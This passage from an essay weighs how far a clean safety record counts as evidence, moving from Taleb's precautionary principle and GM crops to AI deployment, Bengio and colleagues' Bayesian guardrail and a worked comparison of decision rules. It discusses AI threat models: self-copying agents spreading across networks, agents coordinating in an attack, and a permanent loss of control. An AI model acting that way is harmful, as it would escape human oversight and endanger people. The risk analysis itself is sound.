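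Defenders of genetically modified crops point out that from the sixteenth century, people introduced potatoes, tomatoes and other American plants to the Old World without causing an environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues call this argument the *potato fallacy*. They reply that farmers had developed those plants gradually, in surroundings that would have stopped a harmful variety from spreading. Even if modified crops were developed the same way, they add, many harmless introductions would not show that the next one is safe.

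The history of the potato gives some support to their warning. Europeans had grown it for more than two centuries when a potato disease from the Americas struck in 1845. By then much of Ireland's population depended on the crop, and largely on a single variety. About a million people died. The earlier, safer centuries were poor evidence of what would happen once millions of people relied on one variety. However, the famine was not ruin in the paper's sense, and the potato plant itself had not become harmful.

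The *Russian roulette fallacy* is to call a game of Russian roulette safe because nobody died last time. Comparing AI deployment to this game is persuasive partly because we already know that the gun is loaded. Someone certain of that learns nothing about whether it is loaded by surviving, since evidence can't change a probability of 100%. Suppose instead that a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet. After ten harmless pulls, with a fresh spin before each, the probability that it is empty is 86%. With 1,000 chambers, the probability would be barely above 50%. People who disagree about AI disagree about whether deploying it risks catastrophe at all, so a comparison that assumes the risk exists can't settle the question.

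Taleb and colleagues use a clean record themselves. They argue that natural variation carries practically no risk of ruin because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations a day for three billion years. They say this large a sample deserves respect for its "sheer statistical power". At 95% confidence, three billion clean years put an upper limit of one in a billion on the yearly risk, while four clean years put it at 53%. Since the same method gives both figures, much of this dispute is about sample size.

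The paper nearly concedes this when it says that changes to a whole system need a very long history before the lack of harm carries "any weight". But the evidence in a long record is the sum of the evidence in its parts. If a single clean year had no weight, three billion of them would have none either. More accurately, a few clean years carry too little weight to establish near-certainty.

Nature's record also has weaknesses. Taleb and colleagues say that without this survival "we would not be here", so the selection effect from the previous section applies to it. They acknowledge that the fossil record contains several mass extinctions. A long record of natural variation may also be weak evidence about engineered changes, as they argue themselves when discussing potatoes.

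The 2008 financial crisis shows how a long record can mislead. Economies had been so stable since the 1980s that economists called the period the "great moderation". As this record grew longer, banks became more dependent on one another, so a failure in one place could spread more easily.

Taleb has also relied on a much shorter record. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in 2023 that he was at first inclined to wait before accepting the Covid vaccines, but changed his mind after about a billion doses. He reasoned that even if a harm takes years to appear on average, the earliest cases appear much sooner, and that people were watching the vaccines too closely to miss them.

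An example with invented numbers shows why this is a good argument. Suppose a vaccine eventually harms 1 person in 10,000, after a delay that averages ten years, with the same chance of onset in every month. Among a billion people, 100,000 will be harmed, about 2,500 of them in the first three months. A worldwide catastrophe gives no such early sample, because there is only one world to observe. Even if one were coming, with the same pattern of delay, it would have only a 33% chance of happening within four years. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence against harm to individuals after a few months but still be weak evidence against a worldwide catastrophe after several years.

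### The objection from paralysis

Critics reply that Taleb's rule would block almost every new technology. No inventor can show with near-certainty that a new technology will never have an unforeseen, worldwide effect, because nobody can list effects they haven't foreseen. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every benefit. Refusing a technology might also lead to ruin, for example if it would have stopped a pandemic, so the rule would forbid both using the technology and refusing it.

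The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a precautionary principle strong enough to oppose every serious risk also opposes regulation, because regulation creates risks of its own. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes his prediction that loss aversion will make people "downplay the foregone benefits" of a technology they restrict.

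Philosophers have compared the argument from infinite harm to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the best bet. The standard reply is that a different god might punish that belief, so the stakes are infinite on both sides. Neil Manson applied this reply to the precautionary principle in 2002. The discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog contains an unintended example. One commenter imagines that modified crops start a chain of events that kills off the bees over a decade. Another replies that the crops might equally save the bees from an imminent extinction.

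Gelman distrusts appeals to "the burden of proof" and "near-certainty" because they resemble what he calls a one-sided bet, in which someone counts the possible loss and leaves out the possible gain. But he agrees that risks that strike everyone at once need different treatment from risks that strike people separately, such as car crashes. A commenter living in northern India objects that people there already live in a nutritional catastrophe, so keeping a crop off the market is not a neutral starting point for them.

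Taleb and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, which they call the *paralysis fallacy*. They reply that people cross the road despite the danger but look first, and that one pedestrian's death does not kill everyone else. They say progress has always come from trial and error in which each mistake was limited and taught people how to do better. They ask only that no experiment put the whole system at risk.

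Restricting the rule to systemic, irreversible harm is a good answer to the charge that it would block every new technology. A new drill, medicine or bridge can kill people, but it can't plausibly end civilisation, so ordinary risk management applies. The restriction doesn't answer the charge about tiny probabilities. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, opponents went to court because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which would have been systemic and irreversible harm. If the only acceptable probability of such harm is exactly zero, nobody should have switched the machine on.

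Near-certainty about safety is sometimes possible without any track record. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of fears about AI, describes how physicists wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. So the demand for proof of safety can sometimes be met, but only with a good theory of how the harm would happen.

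A simpler solution to the problem of infinite losses is to treat the loss as very large but finite. Another commenter on Gelman's post argues that humanity's future is limited, so ruin can only remove a finite amount of value. If other causes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, our expected future is about 10,000 years. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it is an expected loss of about a third of a second, while a 4% chance is an expected loss of 400 years. By this measure, the collider is acceptable, but a 4% chance of ruin remains intolerable for almost any benefit.

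If losses are finite, we can also weigh the risks of inaction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in arguments about AI, and says the result sounds much more plausible. AI might, for example, help to design a universal vaccine or prevent an asteroid strike. But the size of the risks matters more than how the two phrases sound. Suppose that other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin and that AI would halve it, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. If there is a 40% chance that AI itself carries a 10% yearly risk, it adds 4 points on average. At these figures, AI would lower the total risk only if the probability that it is dangerous were below 0.5%.

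Taleb and colleagues would resist using a new technology in this way even if the calculation came out in its favour. They think that in a complex system, action against one threat tends to create others, so it is better to remove the cause of a threat than to add a remedy. Doctors have often learned this about treatments, and the paper lists about twenty examples, including thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. The presumption is reasonable, but some threats, such as asteroids, don't come from anything people could stop doing.

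### Why reactors pass and crops fail

Taleb and colleagues test their rule on nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They accept nuclear power in small amounts. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the risks thoroughly and the damage is mostly regional, so cost-benefit analysis applies. They would invoke the precautionary principle against nuclear power on a very large scale, where an unseen danger might no longer be local.

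They reject genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate them. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were modified. The paper argues that traditional breeding makes small changes that die out locally if they go wrong, whereas genetic engineering makes large changes to crops that farmers then plant everywhere.

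Taleb explained the distinction to Ferriss by comparing swimming pools with Covid. If he drowns in his pool, his neighbour's chance of drowning does not change, but if he dies of Covid, his neighbour's chance of dying of it rises. He therefore considers a thousand small reactors a thin-tailed risk, since they would not all explode together. The rule also allows vaccines, because a side effect does not spread between patients.

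The test of whether one failure makes others more likely is principled and does not depend on how frightening a technology seems, but it is hard to apply. Taleb and his coauthor Read disagree about nuclear power, which Read considers more dangerous. Taleb and his coauthors also exempt antibiotics as long as the use stays local, although their table of medical side effects includes resistant bacteria, which spread around the world.

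The test is also incomplete, because something can spread without being able to cause ruin, as ordinary crops do. Commenters on Gelman's post object that "modified organisms" include rice with added vitamin A, maize that produces an insecticide, sterile mosquitoes, and bacteria that make medicines, which have little in common except the technique. Breeders also produce new varieties by exposing plants to radiation, which alters their genes at random, and the paper does not object to that. Judging which of these could cause a worldwide disaster requires knowledge of the biology.

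Taleb and colleagues answer this with what they call the *carpenter fallacy*. To understand the odds at roulette, people consult an expert on probability, not the carpenter who built the wheel. That works for an ideal wheel, but the carpenter may be the best person to ask whether a particular wheel is biased. Similarly, we can use probability theory to explain why ruin would matter so much, but not to find out whether a gene for vitamin A could cause it.

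Genetically modified crops have been in commercial use for about thirty years, twelve of them since the paper appeared. No worldwide ecological or medical disaster has followed. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were riskier to health than other foods. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods for years, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major farming problem. A review by Klümper and Qaim, which one of Gelman's commenters cites, found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37% on average.

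This count of clean years is weaker evidence than it looks. Thirty clean years put an upper limit of about 9.5% on the yearly risk, at 95% confidence. The twelve years since 2014 favor "no risk" over a yearly risk of 10% by a likelihood ratio of 3.5, but over a yearly risk of 1% by only 1.13. Taleb never named a yearly risk, so the count can't refute him. The comparison between continents and the lack of any known route to disaster are better reasons to think he was wrong about most of these crops, and both come from studying the crops themselves.

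### Technologies that people feared before

Many people compare AI with earlier inventions that caused alarm but proved survivable. Persuasion lists the printing press, railways, cars, aviation, radio, television, nuclear energy, genetic engineering and automated trading as major advances that needed regulation. Such a list is a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in the next one.

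None of those nine technologies has ended civilisation. If we treat them as nine independent trials, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 11 chance of doing so, and the 95% upper limit is 28%. A hundred harmless technologies would lower those figures to about 1% and 3%, which still would not rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

Most of these cases are also poor trials. A printing press could not have killed everyone, so its record is like that of an AI system below the capability threshold. Only a few earlier technologies seemed able to cause a worldwide catastrophe directly, and people often handled those with special care. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on safety rules, and relaxed the rules as they learned more. The good outcome is evidence about genetic engineering done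 with those precautions, so it doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

The list is better evidence about how reliable alarm over new technology is. If people have often predicted disaster from technologies that proved manageable, a prediction of disaster is weak evidence by itself. This should lower our confidence in warnings about AI that rest on unease about anything new, but it matters less for warnings that describe a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe.

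In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class can be used to estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They say such an event would be too unlike anything in the past, and that we also lack a theory from which to calculate its probability. They conclude that the published estimates are mostly personal judgement and that governments should not base policy on them. Their objection applies to reassuring comparisons with earlier technologies as much as to alarming ones with species that humans drove to extinction. Elsewhere they compare AI with electricity and the internet to predict how quickly people will adopt it. This is compatible with their objection, because a comparison can help predict the pace of adoption without helping to estimate the chance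 of extinction.

If no reference class fits, we are left very uncertain, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that every specific vision of the future with AI, including the disastrous ones, is improbable, and that "we should take the plunge". Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect it to be fine. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, puts the existential risk from AI at 33%, so he agrees that AI may well turn out fine.

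Taleb also argues that more uncertainty calls for more caution. *The Precautionary Principle* shows mathematically that if ruin lies far out in the tail, widening the distribution of outcomes makes ruin more likely, whatever happens on the favourable side. If outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin is ten standard deviations from the average, doubling the spread raises the chance of ruin from about 1 in 10^23 to 1 in 3.5 million, which is still small. With the fat-tailed power law from the previous section (a = 1.1), doubling the scale of losses raises the chance of a loss above 10 from 8% to 17%. The argument holds when we know that a danger exists but are uncertain about its size. It may not hold when we are unsure whether there is any danger, because there may be none.

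### Where AI falls in the four quadrants

Taleb's recent comments on AI have been about money. In a February 2026 interview with Kniazhevich, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*, he predicted bankruptcies among software companies and warned of a large fall in share prices. He did not discuss whether AI could ruin humanity, so applying the 2014 rule to AI requires some interpretation. The natural starting point is to classify individual uses of AI rather than judge AI as a whole.

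| Quadrant | A possible AI example |
| --- | --- |
| I: local, thin tails | A program that sorts one company's invoices |
| II: systemic, thin tails | A translation tool that millions use, whose errors stay small and separate |
| III: local, fat tails | A system that controls one chemical plant |
| IV: systemic, fat tails | Agents that can copy themselves across networks, or one model that runs the power grids of many countries |

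The result of Taleb's swimming-pool test is worrying for large models. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so one copy's failure makes failures in the others more likely. Agents can also influence one another directly, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face. In this respect, a million copies of one model are more like one very large reactor than a thousand small ones.

A technology belongs in the fourth quadrant only if its failures spread and ruin is possible. Someone who thinks current models can't cause a catastrophe will put a popular chatbot in the second quadrant, while someone who thinks they may already be able to will put it in the fourth. The rule was meant to avoid arguments about probability, but this disagreement is largely about how likely it is that current models can cause a catastrophe.

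The rule would forbid deployment for now in uses that clearly belong in the fourth quadrant, because nobody has a theory of AI behaviour comparable to the physics behind the 1945 calculation. A trial run to collect a clean record would not help, because the trial itself would risk ruin. The rule allows developers to move a use into another quadrant. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop a failure from spreading, which for AI could mean running different models in different power grids, keeping agents off the open internet, or limiting how many can work together. They are also suspicious of added remedies, which counts against relying on more AI systems to monitor the first ones.

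Staged expansion, in which each clean period justifies a slightly larger deployment, is compatible with Taleb's rule only if early failures would be small. It gives no protection if recovery from the first serious failure is impossible, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect with a sufficiently powerful system.

### One decision under three rules

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a cautious rule that does not need infinite losses. They designed it as a *guardrail*, a check that an AI system must pass before each action, but it can also be applied to deployment decisions. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so the others could outvote that member. Always acting on the highest estimate of harm ensures that the committee never underestimates the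 true risk, but it could let a very implausible theory block everything.

They therefore act on the theory that gives the highest chance of harm among those still plausible given the data. Their rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any theory it keeps puts the chance of harm above a limit C. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule keeps the true theory at every step.

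To compare the rules, suppose a government must decide whether to allow a kind of AI system for another year. It starts by considering it equally likely that the system carries no risk and that it carries a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe. As calculated earlier, four clean years lower the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year from 5% to about 4%. A year of use without a catastrophe is worth one unit. For the cautious rule, α is 2% and C is 1%. The table also includes a milder version of the ruin rule, which counts a yearly risk below one in a million as near-certain safety.

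| Rule | With no record | After four clean years | Clean years needed before the rule allows another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, if a catastrophe costs 22 units | Stop (expected loss 1.1) | Continue (expected loss 0.88) | 2 |
| Expected value, if a catastrophe costs 1,000 units | Stop (expected loss 50) | Stop (expected loss 40) | 44 |
| Cautious rule | Stop (worst plausible risk 10%) | Stop (worst plausible risk 10%) | 37 |
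| Ruin rule with a limit of one in a million | Stop (risk 5%) | Stop (risk 4%) | 110 |
| Ruin rule with infinite loss | Stop | Stop | No number is enough |

Under expected value, the clean record changes the decision if the loss from a catastrophe is between 20 and 25 units. Below 20 the government would have continued anyway, and above 25 it should still stop. Mass death or a permanent loss of control would surely be a much greater loss than 25 years of benefits, so the record makes no difference for someone who starts at even odds. It can change the decision for someone who starts with a low probability of danger. If the loss is 1,000 units, that starting probability has to be between 1% and 1.5%.

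The ruin rule with a one-in-a-million limit works the same way, but at a much lower level of risk. A ratio of 1.5 changes the decision only if the yearly risk was already between 1 and 1.5 in a million. If the loss is infinite, no clean record can change the decision, because it never lowers the risk to exactly zero.

Under the cautious rule, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 matters only if other evidence has already lowered the dangerous theory's probability to between 2% and 3%. The four clean years then push it below the cut-off, α. They can't do so alone if the rule is to guarantee a 95% chance of keeping the dangerous theory when it is true. For that guarantee, α must be less than a twentieth of the theory's prior probability. The rule then drops the theory only after its probability has fallen by a factor of more than 20, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can lower it by a factor of 1.5 at most.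 If the theory puts the yearly risk at 10%, a
 fall that large takes at least 29 clean years.

In this example, if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the cautious rule allows deployment seven years sooner than the expected-value rule. Once the probability of the dangerous theory falls below the cut-off, the cautious rule gives it no weight, while the expected-value rule still multiplies the remaining 2% by the size of the loss. A rule based on the worst plausible theory can therefore be too lax if the loss is enormous and the cut-off is too high.

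If the cut-off α is too low, the rule blocks almost every action. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options and "dies" if the reward exceeds a set level. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the average risk across all theories. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theory that fits all the data may still classify harmless actions as harmful.

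The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with a prior above zero. Taleb and colleagues worry most about dangers nobody has thought of, and the cautious rule doesn't protect against those. All three rules also require someone to judge, before the record begins, what could go wrong. If, under the dangerous theory, catastrophe becomes possible only with more capable systems, the likelihood ratio for the past four years is 1, and the clean record changes none of the decisions.
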